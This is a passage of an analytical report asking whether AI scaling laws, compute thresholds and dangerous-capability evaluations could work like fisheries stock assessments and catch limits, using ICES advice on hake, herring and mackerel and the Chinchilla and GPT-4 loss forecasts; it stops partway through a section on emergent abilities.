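# Whether scaling laws and dangerous-capability evaluations could serve AI as stock assessments serve fisheries

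## How a stock assessment produces a catch limit, and what an AI equivalent would need

A stock assessment uses a model to estimate the size of a fish population and the effect of fishing on it. Fisheries scientists call the population a stock, usually meaning one species in one stretch of sea. Governments use the estimate to set a catch limit, or total allowable catch, which is the total weight of fish that boats may legally take from the stock in a year. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, produces most of the estimates for the northeast Atlantic. It advises the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands, among others.

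A catch limit forces boats to stay in harbour when they could profitably be at sea, so their owners will want to know how the limit was calculated. Anyone who wants binding limits on AI development faces the same demand. Three kinds of numbers are available for AI: the amount of computation used to build a model, the formulas that predict how performance improves with that computation, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. A stock assessment does much more than count fish, and whether any of these numbers could serve the same purpose depends on what else an assessment does.

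### From surveys and landings to an estimate

Nobody can count the fish in a sea, so assessors work from indirect evidence. Some comes from the catch, as ports record the weight that boats land and samplers measure the length and age of some of the fish. The rest comes from scientific surveys, in which a research vessel tows the same kind of net over the same grounds every year. Commercial boats go where the fish are, so their catches can stay high while a stock shrinks. A survey visits poor grounds as well as good ones, so its average haul should rise and fall with the stock.

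The survey yields only a relative index of the stock's size, which assessors use the catch to convert to tonnes. Suppose that boats take 100,000 tonnes from a stock, that births and natural deaths cancel out, and that the survey index then falls by a tenth. The stock must have held about a million tonnes before the catch. Assessors apply this reasoning to decades of data by fitting a population model, searching for the history of births, growth and deaths that best matches both the index and the catches.

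The simplest models track only the stock's total weight. More detailed ones follow each year's young fish as they age. For northern hake, ICES's *Hake (Merluccius merluccius) in subareas 4, 6, and 7* (2025) uses a model that separates fish by length, age and sex and draws on commercial catches and five series of French, Spanish and Irish surveys. Some inputs are assumptions. ICES's *Ling (Molva molva) in Division 5.b (Faroes grounds)* (2026) sets the rate at which ling die of natural causes at 0.15 in every year. Survey results are comparable across years only if the method stays the same. When the Faroese surveys changed their gear between 2021 and 2024, they caught fewer small ling, and ICES had to give those years less weight.

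Managers need a catch limit for next year, but the data end last year. According to a manual by FAO, the United Nations' food agency, assessors usually project the stock over two years, the year of the assessment and the year of the catch limit. They must therefore assume how much boats will catch in the meantime and how many young fish will join the stock. These assumptions can strongly affect the forecast. For northeast Atlantic mackerel, ICES (2025) assumed, rather than estimated, the numbers of fish that would make up more than 40% of the 2027 spawning stock in its forecast, those aged two and three.

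### The Schaefer model and an invented stock

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a model that the American fisheries scientist Milner Schaefer published in 1954. It has one equation:

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − catch

B is the stock's biomass, or total weight, and dB/dt is how fast it changes. K is the biomass at which an unfished stock levels off, and r is the rate at which a very small stock grows. The bracket is close to 1 when the stock is very small and falls to 0 when it reaches K. Growth is slow when the stock is small because there are few fish to breed, and slow again near K because food and space run out. In between, the stock produces a surplus that boats can take without shrinking it.

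An invented stock has a carrying capacity K of 1,000,000 tonnes and an intrinsic growth rate r of 0.4 a year. At biomass B, it grows by rB − rB²/K a year before fishing. This growth peaks where its slope, r − 2rB/K, is zero, which is at B = K/2, or 500,000 tonnes. Growth there is rK/4, or 100,000 tonnes a year. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest average catch the stock can support indefinitely. Dividing it by the biomass gives a fishing rate of 100,000/500,000 = 0.2.

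It might seem natural to write 100,000 tonnes into law and leave it there. But suppose a bad year takes the stock down to 450,000 tonnes. Growth is now 99,000 tonnes, so a fixed catch of 100,000 removes more than the stock replaces. The gap widens as the stock falls, and reaches 16,000 tonnes a year by the time the stock is at 300,000. A fixed rate of 0.2 behaves better: at 450,000 tonnes it allows a catch of only 90,000, and the stock grows back by 9,000. ICES accordingly chooses a fishing rate first and converts it into tonnes afterwards. Catches that vary with the stock, as ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) explains, also come closer on average to the maximum sustainable yield than the largest constant catch that would be safe. (ICES mostly uses an instantaneous rate where the example has a simple yearly fraction, a difference that does not matter here.)

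### Reference points, the buffer and the harvest rule

A reference point is a value of a measured quantity that marks a target or a danger line. The fishing rate of 0.2 is a target. ICES's danger line is the stock size below which there is a high risk that too few young fish will join the stock. Schaefer's equation has no such line, because in it even a tiny stock recovers once fishing stops, which may not be true of real stocks. A workshop report by ICES (2022) discusses the Allee effect, in which population growth per fish falls as a stock shrinks, and cites evidence of it in four of nine herring stocks in the northeast Atlantic.

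Suppose the danger line for the invented stock is 200,000 tonnes, which is a fifth of the unfished weight and two fifths of the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Canada's provisional guidance and four of the five international bodies that manage tuna would put the line in the same place. But under the rules compared in another ICES workshop report (2022), the usual American line for an overfished stock would be 250,000 tonnes, New Zealand would consider closing the fishery at 100,000, and the tuna commission for the eastern Pacific would draw its line near 67,000.

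Assessors can only estimate the stock. If their best estimate is exactly at the danger line of 200,000 tonnes, the true stock is about as likely to be below the line as above it. ICES therefore adds a buffer by multiplying the danger line by exp(1.645σ), where σ is the standard error of the logarithm of the estimate, or roughly the typical error as a proportion of the stock. According to Magnusson's software documentation page *Bpa*, the purpose is to show whether assessors can be at least 95% sure that the stock is above the danger line. The figure 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves 5% of a bell curve in one tail. With σ = 0.2, the buffered line is 200,000 × exp(0.329), or about 278,000 tonnes. At the same σ, an estimate of 250,000 tonnes leaves a chance of about 13% that the true stock is already under 200,000.

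What happens between the two lines is the business of the harvest rule, a formula fixed in advance that turns the assessed state of a stock into a catch. Under ICES's rule for well-studied, long-lived stocks, boats may fish at the full rate while the stock is at or above a trigger point, which ICES normally places at the buffered line. Below the trigger the rate falls in proportion:

fishing rate = full rate × stock ÷ trigger

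If that reduced rate would still leave the stock below the danger line at the end of the forecast, ICES advises cutting the catch further. It advises no catch if nothing else would bring the stock back, or if the forecast depends too heavily on assumptions.

If the invented stock is 250,000 tonnes, the rate is 0.2 × 250,000/278,000, or 0.18, and the catch is about 45,000 tonnes. The same steps give the following results for other stock sizes, with growth calculated one year at a time.

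| Stock at start of year (tonnes) | Fishing rate | Catch | Growth before fishing | Stock a year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | 0.20 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 350,000 | 0.20 | 70,000 | 91,000 | 371,000 |
| 250,000 | 0.18 | 45,000 | 75,000 | 280,000 |
| 210,000 | 0.15 | 32,000 | 66,000 | 245,000 |
| 150,000 | under 0.01 | 1,000 at most | 51,000 | 200,000 |

In the last row, the proportional formula alone would allow a catch of about 16,000 tonnes, but the stock would then end the year near 185,000 tonnes, still under the danger line.

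Irish Sea herring is a real example of the third row. In ICES's *Herring (Clupea harengus) in Division 7.a North of 52°30’N (Irish Sea)* (2025), the spawning stock was 9,358 tonnes, below the trigger of 11,793, so the rule lowered the fishing rate from 0.25 to 0.198 and the advised catch for 2026 from 3,605 tonnes to 2,935. Ling around the Faroes is in a worse state, with a spawning stock forecast at 7,132 tonnes for 2027, below the danger line of 9,340. The proportional formula would have given a catch of 1,006 tonnes, but ICES advised zero because the forecast of a recovery depended on a guess about the catch in 2026.

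Harvest rules differ as much as danger lines do. Canada's provisional guidance lowers the fishing rate in a straight line as the stock shrinks, reaching zero at the danger line. For the invented stock at 250,000 tonnes, it would allow a catch of at most 12,500 tonnes, while ICES's rule would allow 45,000. The biology and the estimate are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from a choice about how much risk to take and how fast to rebuild.

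### From advice to a legal limit

Northern hake illustrates the full calculation. ICES puts its danger line at 61,563 tonnes of spawning females. With σ = 0.147, the buffered line is 78,405 tonnes. The forecast for 2026 was above that, at 110,427 tonnes, so the full fishing rate of 0.24 applied. ICES therefore advised a catch of no more than 54,912 tonnes. It also projected the 2027 stock of spawning females under a range of catches. The stock would reach about 140,000 tonnes with no fishing and about 104,500 tonnes with the advised catch. A catch of 124,324 tonnes would reduce it to exactly the danger line.

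Once the scientists have finished, politicians set the limit. In the European Union, according to ClientEarth's *Linking the law to biological reference points used in scientific advice*, ICES translates the law's requirements into catch figures, the European Commission proposes limits, and the member states' ministers decide on them in the Council. Ministers can depart from the advice. FAO regards this as ordinary because decisions also rest on social and economic grounds, and it says assessors should therefore work out the biological effect of whatever ministers choose. For hake, the agreed limits for 2023 and 2024 matched the advice to the tonne, but the 2025 limit was 58,272 tonnes against advice of 52,466.

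### The AI terms

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Their behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers through training, in which they run the model over vast amounts of text and correct it after each prediction.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. American state laws use 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, as a threshold at which duties begin.

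Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. The loss would be 0.69 for a model that always gave that piece a probability of one half, and zero for a perfect model. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or another measure of performance, to training compute, model size or the amount of data.

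A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a frontier model from two years ago may be unremarkable now. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Dangerous-capability evaluations, the most important kind here, test whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network.

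### Six conditions

This report draws the six conditions below from fisheries practice. They describe what the chain from survey to catch limit relies on when it works as designed, but many fisheries are managed without meeting all of them. ICES sorts stocks into six categories by how much it knows about them, and the full chain applies only to the best-known stocks. In the workshop report that compares danger lines, 138 stocks received advice under simpler precautionary methods and 60 under the maximum sustainable yield approach. For some of the least-known stocks, the only data are landings. An AI measure that fell short on one condition might still support a cruder limit.

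1. **A model forecasts the outcome from the quantity that the law limits.** For Irish Sea herring, ICES could attach a risk to every catch that ministers might choose. With no catch in 2026, the chance of the stock being under the danger line that year was 1.2%; with the advised 2,935 tonnes, 8.5%; with 8,335 tonnes, 50%. A minister who adds a thousand tonnes can see what the addition costs. The AI candidate is the scaling law, which forecasts loss from training compute. The awkward part is that loss is a measure of prediction and the public worries about harm, so a second step has to lead from one to the other.

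2. **Inspectors can count that quantity, and it keeps its meaning over time.** A tonne of ling on the quay is a tonne in any year. The Faroe Islands, however, limit days of fishing instead of tonnes, and ICES cannot tell them how many days to allow, because nobody knows how catch relates to days at sea in that fishery. A day is easy to count, but a better-equipped boat catches more in it. In AI the candidate is training compute, and the doubt about it is of the same sort: algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, lets developers reach the same performance with fewer operations.

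3. **Someone can measure the state of concern.** In a fishery this is the weight of fish old enough to spawn. Surveys track it separately from the commercial catch, so the assessors do not depend wholly on the industry's own records. For AI the state of concern is what a model could do in the wrong hands, or on its own account, and dangerous-capability evaluations are the candidate for measuring it.

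4. **Assessors know the size of the error, and a buffer covers it.** The exp(1.645σ) formula is only as good as σ, which covers scatter around the truth and does nothing about an error that runs in one direction. The ling assessment has a tendency to underestimate the spawning stock, for instance, and σ takes no account of that. The AI candidates are the statistical error on scaling laws and test scores, together with any safety margin that a developer leaves between the test result that prompts action and the ability it fears. The margin would have to cover the elicitation gap: the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what the model can do with better prompting, tools or further training.

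5. **There is an agreed danger line.** Agreement matters more here than precision, because the biology often fails to supply a clear line. Of 79 stocks that ICES reviewed, 32 had a danger line at the smallest stock size on record, which reflects how hard boats happened to have fished in the past. For herring west of Scotland, the possible lines in ICES's workshop report run from 46,600 tonnes to 430,770, depending on the statistical method. The system still functions once the parties settle on a figure and a procedure for revising it, and revision is routine: ICES considers its reference points for maximum sustainable yield valid for five to ten years at most. AI's candidates are capability thresholds, descriptions of a level of ability at which a developer or a regulator must act.

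6. **The parties accept one assessor and a rule that turns its number into a limit.** The European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands all fish for blue whiting, and all have agreed to one long-term strategy for it. ICES applies the strategy to its own assessment, and the advice sheet for 2026, Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Blue whiting Micromesistius poutassou* (2025), gives a single figure, 851,344 tonnes. Accepting the assessor does not guarantee peace, as the long quarrel over shares of northeast Atlantic mackerel shows, but the parties at least quarrel over the same number. In AI the candidates for assessor are government testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and the candidates for a rule are compute thresholds in law and the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. Most of these rules are triggers, which start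 duties such as testing or reporting. A catch limit is a cap: it forbids going further.

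## How accurate stock assessments are and whether states obey them

The number behind a catch limit can be accurate, accepted or obeyed. It is accurate if it is close to the real size of the stock, accepted if the parties agree to base their arguments on it, whatever they privately think of it, and obeyed if ministers write it into law and fishing crews keep to it. Fisheries often achieve one of these without the others, and their record is a fairer standard for AI measures than a perfect score on the six conditions.

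### Errors in the estimates

There is no true count of fish, so Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) checked old assessments against newer ones in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world’s fisheries*. Each assessment estimates the stock for every past year as well as the latest one, so an assessment made in 2020 includes a new figure for 2010, based on ten more years of data than the figure managers saw at the time. They made 756 such comparisons for 230 stocks. To put large and small stocks on one scale, they divided each year's spawning stock by the largest on record for that stock. They called a stock overfished if the result was under 0.4 and collapsed if it was under 0.1.

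On average, the original assessments put this ratio 11.5% higher than the latest ones did, but 17% of them gave more than one and a half times the latest value, and 8.5% gave more than double. With 14 years of hindsight, the original figures looked about twice as high as they should have been for collapsed stocks and about a fifth too low for healthy ones, so managers got the worst information about the stocks that most needed protection.

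The errors were also largest in the final year of each assessment, which produces what Edgar and colleagues call phantom recoveries. Suppose a stock has stayed at 100,000 tonnes for years. This year's assessment gets the earlier years about right but puts the latest one at 130,000, so managers see a recovery and may allow more fishing. Next year's assessment corrects that figure but overestimates the new final year, so it again shows a recovery even though the stock hasn't grown.

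Saving Seafood (2024) reported that two fisheries scientists dismissed much of this when the paper appeared. Steven Cadrin called the findings invalid, partly because the latest assessment may be as wrong as the earlier ones. Ray Hilborn said many managers already check past estimates for a tendency to be too high or too low and correct for it.

Cadrin's objection is stronger against the twofold error for collapsed stocks than against the overall tendency to overestimate. If the latest assessments were merely noisy, the older estimates should look too high about as often as too low, but they looked too high for 152 stocks and too low for 77. The twofold error is less certain because Edgar and colleagues sorted the stocks by their latest estimates. A stock whose latest estimate happens to be too low is more likely to count as collapsed, and its older estimates will then look too high even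 if they were right. The same effect would make healthy stocks look underestimated, and they did. Sorting the stocks by their condition five years earlier changed little, but that only partly answers the objection if one assessment supplied both figures.

If the correction Hilborn described in his reply were effective, recent assessments should be less biased than old ones, but Edgar and colleagues found no sign that they were. Their sample also leans towards well-studied fisheries. Hilborn was more worried that about half of the world's stocks have no assessment.

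*Taking stock of global fisheries* (Froese and Pauly, 2024), a commentary published alongside the paper, criticizes the models mainly for assuming that depleted stocks are more productive than they are. Some models have more than 40 parameters and settings, and assessors often fix the ones they cannot estimate at values that worked before. Only a few experts with the original data and settings can then reproduce the result. Froese and Pauly recommend that managers who doubt a model use the lower end of the estimated range instead of the middle.

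The usual buffer is small compared with assessment errors. Edgar and colleagues found that estimates for the same stock in the same year differed by a factor of 1.40 on average between assessments. ICES starts to lower the fishing rate for northeast Atlantic mackerel when the stock falls to 1.34 times the danger line. An ordinary revision could use up that margin, although revisions often move the danger line as well.

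### Northern cod and the commercial catch rate

Canada closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador, once the largest cod fishery in the world, in 1992 after the stock collapsed. In *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* (1996), Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire warn above all that assessors who use the commercial catch rate to track the size of a stock run a serious risk of overestimating it. The catch rate is the weight of fish that boats catch for a given effort, such as an hour of trawling.

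The catch rate depends on the crew's skill as well as the size of the stock. Suppose crews get 4% better each year at finding and catching cod. After ten years, an hour of trawling catches 48% more from a stock of the same size. If the stock has shrunk by almost a third, the catch rate will not have changed, and an assessor who trusts it will report that the stock is stable. Scientific surveys avoid this problem, and Walters and Maguire concluded that governments must keep paying for them whatever model the assessors use.

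Walters and Maguire also blamed optimistic long-term forecasts, which encouraged the industry to build more capacity than the cod could support. Once the boats and fish plants exist, every later cut in the catch costs more. The cod's fertility did not save it either, and they warned that fishing can leave a spawning stock too small to replace itself even in a species whose females lay huge numbers of eggs.

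### The quarrel over maximum sustainable yield

Even a perfectly accurate assessment could serve a bad target. Peter Larkin, a Canadian fisheries biologist, made the best-known case against maximum sustainable yield in *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield* (1977). Larkin argued that fishing a species for its largest average catch can destroy its less productive local populations. It also leaves fewer old fish, so the stock depends more heavily on each year's births. Species eat and compete with one another, so fleets cannot take the maximum from all of them at once. In a mock epitaph in verse, Larkin added that the concept had set yields too high and included no rule for dividing them.

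The historian Carmel Finley, in *All the Fish in the Sea* (2011), regards maximum sustainable yield as more a policy than a scientific finding. The US State Department adopted it as the goal of American fisheries policy in 1949, five years before Schaefer published the equation that now illustrates it. By Finley's account, it suited both American tuna and salmon fishermen. The tuna fishermen wanted access to waters off Latin America, and the doctrine let them keep fishing until scientists could show that a stock was in trouble. The salmon fishermen wanted to keep Japanese boats away, and the claim that Americans were already taking the full sustainable yield gave them a reason to exclude newcomers.

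Defenders have mostly answered by changing how managers use the concept. Pamela Mace, a New Zealand fisheries scientist, argued in 2001 that the fishing rate for maximum sustainable yield should be an upper limit, with the target set below it. ICES's harvest rule is also far safer than a constant maximum catch. The underlying curve also has some support. Froese and Pauly describe a test on catch and biomass records from nearly 100 stocks, in which a two-parameter model like Schaefer's fit most of the observations. A widely used model with many parameters did not, and it fit depleted stocks especially badly.

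Finley's history explains why governments chose this target, but the target's political convenience doesn't make it wrong. The history's more lasting point is that when scientists bear the burden of proving harm before fishing is restricted, every uncertainty in the assessment favours more fishing.

### Northeast Atlantic mackerel

In September 2025, ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) put the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below the danger line of 3.07 million. The proportional part of the harvest rule lowered the fishing rate from 0.191 to 0.127 and gave a catch of 299,010 tonnes for 2026. But the forecast still had the stock below the danger line in 2027. ICES therefore cut the figure until the stock had an even chance of being above the line, and advised a catch of at most 174,357 tonnes, 70% less than its advice for 2025. The advice sheet gave the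 risk for other catches too:

| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Basis | Chance of being below the danger line in 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No fishing | 39% |
| 174,357 | ICES advice | 50% |
| 299,010 | Proportional formula alone | 57% |
| 435,390 | Full fishing rate | 65% |
| 755,143 | Same catch as in 2025 | 79% |

The headline figure depended on a disputed assumption about young fish. According to the Pelagic Advisory Council (2026), a stakeholder body that advises the EU, the expert group that ran the assessment wanted to assume that births would continue at their average since 2014. A separate group, which drafts the advice, started the average in 2017, leaving out three relatively good years, although the experts had found no scientific reason to do so. The council attributes the whole drop from 299,010 to 174,357 tonnes to this change. It did not dispute the final figure but thought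 the secretive process had damaged confidence in ICES. Ian Gatt, who leads the Scottish Pelagic Fishermen's Association, was harsher and blamed "bad assumptions and frankly guesswork", according to Fish Focus' *Scottish mackerel fishermen slam catch advice for 2026*.

In December 2025 the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands set the 2026 catch limit at 299,010 tonnes. They accepted the assessment but chose a higher catch from its table than the headline figure. This raised the risk of missing the line by seven percentage points, though even a complete ban on fishing would have left a 39% risk. The EU, which was not part of the deal, followed the headline figure.

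The agreement divided only part of the catch. In the *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), the four parties' shares add up to 79.45% of the limit, or about 237,600 tonnes, which is 36% more than ICES had advised for all countries combined. Russia then set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Together, the five countries claimed more than the full limit of 299,010 tonnes, not counting any catch by the EU or Greenland.

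According to ICES, mackerel catches had already exceeded its advice by 39% on average since 2010, because each party set its own quota and the quotas added up to more than the advised catch. The excess was about 9% in 2019 and 86% in 2018. The parties disagree over how to share the catch, and the dispute has worsened as mackerel have appeared in new waters. Icelandic boats caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005 and 112,286 tonnes in 2008, an increase that no existing division of the catch had allowed for.

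Disobedience can also damage the assessment itself, because the fishers whom a catch limit restrains also supply much of the data behind it. ICES suspects that boats considerably underreported their mackerel catches before 2000, so its model now gives those years very little weight.

### The 2026 revision

A year later, ICES doubled its advice, to a catch of at most 352,938 tonnes for 2027. The new assessment put the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the danger line, according to *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026) from Havforskningsinstituttet, Norway's marine research institute. The institute's mackerel scientist, Are Salthaug, attributed the change to the fishing countries roughly halving their catch, to about 400,000 tonnes, and to a fair number of two-year-old fish joining the spawning stock. Even if boats kept to the advice, the stock still had a 33% risk of falling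 below the line in 2028.

ICES's 2025 table suggests that the smaller catch affected the new estimate less than the young fish or other revisions did. By that table, a catch of 400,000 tonnes instead of 755,143 would have left only about 70,000 tonnes more spawning fish in 2026. The new estimate is nearly half a million tonnes above what the table implied for a 400,000-tonne catch. The *IESSNS survey report 2026* (2026), on an annual summer survey of the Nordic seas, supports the idea that the supply of young fish improved. Its index of two-year-old mackerel fell sharply between 2022 and 2024, then recovered, and in 2026 was above its average since 2018.

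Much of the doubling also comes from the harvest rule, because a modest change in a stock near a danger line can produce a huge change in the legal limit. A year earlier, the proportional formula gave 299,010 tonnes for 2026, but ICES cut the figure further to bring the stock back to the danger line. The new forecast puts the stock at 3.34 million tonnes in 2028, so that cut no longer applies. The new advice is 18% higher than the formula's earlier result, close to the 17% rise in the estimated stock.

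People drew opposite conclusions from the same figure. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) treated it as an 11% cut, because boats were on course to catch much more than that in 2026. Strong (2026), in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, reported that the advice had doubled and that a happier Gatt said the improvement vindicated the states' decision to set a higher limit for 2026. The improvement is weak evidence for that decision. At 299,010 tonnes, ICES had given the stock a 43% chance of being above the line in 2027, so a good result was quite possible. The argument for the lower figure was about what would happen if the young fish failed to appear.

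An earlier revision had prompted a similar argument. In 2025 ICES changed its assumption about how many mackerel die of natural causes, which raised its estimates of past stock sizes. The Icelandic MP Sigurjón Thórðarson concluded that boats had never overfished the stock, according to FiskerForum's *Re-evaluation indicates mackerel has not been overfished* (2026). But ICES had also raised its reference points for stock size and lowered its reference points for fishing pressure, and the stock was still below the danger line. The revision showed how far stock estimates depend on the rate of natural deaths, which nobody observes directly.

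The states have meanwhile tried to change the harvest rule as well as the catch. When the four parties made their deal, they asked ICES to test several long-term strategies and to simulate what would happen if catches ran 10%, 20% or 30% above its advice every year. In June 2026 they and Greenland asked ICES to assess the effect of a minimum fishing rate, which would let some fishing continue even when the stock was very low. *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules* (ICES, 2026) sets out the request. ICES agreed to the work but kept it out of the headline advice, because the request did not come from all the parties that manage the stock. Talks on the 2027 limit were due in October 2026, and the four parties' shares run through 2028.

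### Acceptance without obedience

States can agree on a total catch and still exceed it, because a country can insist on a larger share than the others would grant. This has happened with blue whiting, even though the parties share one strategy for it. *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*, from the Marine Stewardship Council, which runs a certification scheme for sustainable fisheries, reports that combined catches of blue whiting, mackerel and a Norwegian herring stock exceeded the advice by more than 5.8 million tonnes in eight years.

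Some of the parties have started to enforce catch limits. In 2026 the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which manages fishing in international waters, capped Russian mackerel catches there at 1,495 tonnes. Other members may not refuel boats that exceed the cap or take fish from them at sea. The EU, the United Kingdom and Iceland also apply the limit in their own waters and close their ports to Russian boats that exceed it (Perishable News, *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel*, 2026). *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing* (Sturgeon, 2026) reports that European supermarkets have also demanded a long-term solution for mackerel and herring.

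Better science would not settle these disputes by itself. Northern hake's assessment is ordinary and has the usual uncertainties, yet ministers followed it to the tonne in 2023 and 2024. EU law and the EU's treaty with the United Kingdom had already fixed how to divide the hake. The mackerel parties have an assessor, a danger threshold and a table showing the risks of every catch they might choose, but they still have not all agreed on who must catch less.

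## What scaling laws forecast: loss, capability and emergence

A limit on training compute can work like a catch limit only if someone can forecast what a model trained with that compute could do. Researchers can forecast a model's loss before training it, but predicting its abilities from that loss is much less reliable.

### The loss formula

A developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. The size of a model is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To find the best balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind and fitted a formula to their losses:

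L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by using a finite model, and B/D^β is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text. Both terms shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly. Training takes about 6ND operations. For each token, every parameter needs two operations to make the prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and four more to correct the model afterwards.

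The formula implied that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used the same compute.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the constants. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their best fit differed noticeably from the original:

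Hoffmann: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Besiroglu: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Part of the trouble was that the published paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the last term by about 13% for 100 billion tokens. The software that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed, and this made the error margins far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The refitted constants favour about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla, while the original constants favour about 70.

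If a developer follows the 20-to-1 ratio and has 10^24 FLOP, the equation 6 × N × 20N = 10^24 gives a model of about 91 billion parameters. With a hundred times as much compute, the developer could train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
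| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.903 | 1.960 |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.797 | 1.880 |

Both formulas predict a smooth, slow decline in loss. Under the refit, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the geometric average of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token (e^−L) only from 14.1% to 15.3%. This gain is slightly smaller than the gap between the two formulas at 10^26 FLOP.

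Most of the loss of 1.8 is the floor, E, which no amount of training removes. The part that training can still reduce is 0.104 in one formula and 0.063 in the other. So although the formulas disagree by only 0.08 on the total loss, they differ by a factor of about 1.7 on the reducible part, compared with an average factor of 1.40 between assessments of the same fish stock. The example also extrapolates both formulas a long way, because the largest models used to fit them had about 16 billion parameters.

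*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula describes its own data well when researchers fit it to all the runs. When they fitted it to runs that used less compute and predicted the loss of runs that used more, its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The formula also holds only for well-run training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the settings that developers choose before training, such as how strongly to correct the model after each error. They could see no scaling law in small models when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256. Even then, they warned that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

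A law on AI would limit compute rather than parameters or tokens, so developers could still choose how to divide compute between them. Many train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends because smaller models are cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. At 10^24 FLOP, going from 20 tokens per parameter to 200 raises the loss predicted by the refit only from 1.960 to 1.973. So for a competent developer using a given method, compute nearly determines the loss.

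### What OpenAI forecast about GPT-4

The best-known use of a scaling law on a frontier model is now several years old. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a simpler formula, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using partial results, OpenAI very accurately forecast the model's final loss on some of the company's own code, which was excluded from the training data.

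OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of problems in which a model writes short Python programs. The pass rate is the share of attempts that produce a working program, which is closer to an ability than loss is. The company extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute, so that the pass rate rises towards 100%. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate and most of the others were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

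Forecasters cannot extrapolate from a pass rate of zero, so OpenAI applied the method only to problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in many attempts. Forecasters can therefore use it to estimate how quickly occasional success will become reliable, but they learn nothing about problems that the smaller models never solve.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse at the task. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

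Outsiders could not have made these forecasts or checked them in detail, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training compute or training data.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

A year before GPT-4, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic described the same mixture of success and failure in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that loss is predictable for much the same reason that seasonal averages are more predictable than the weather on a given day. Loss is an average over an enormous variety of text. Any single task is a tiny part of that text, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average moves smoothly.

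Their clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way. They also pointed out that users can ask these models for almost anything, so whole areas of ability may go unnoticed until someone asks the right question. Fisheries assessors don't have this problem, because they know which species to count.

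Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its usual definition: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, performance stays close to guesswork until some scale and then rises well above it. They collected dozens of cases, including these:

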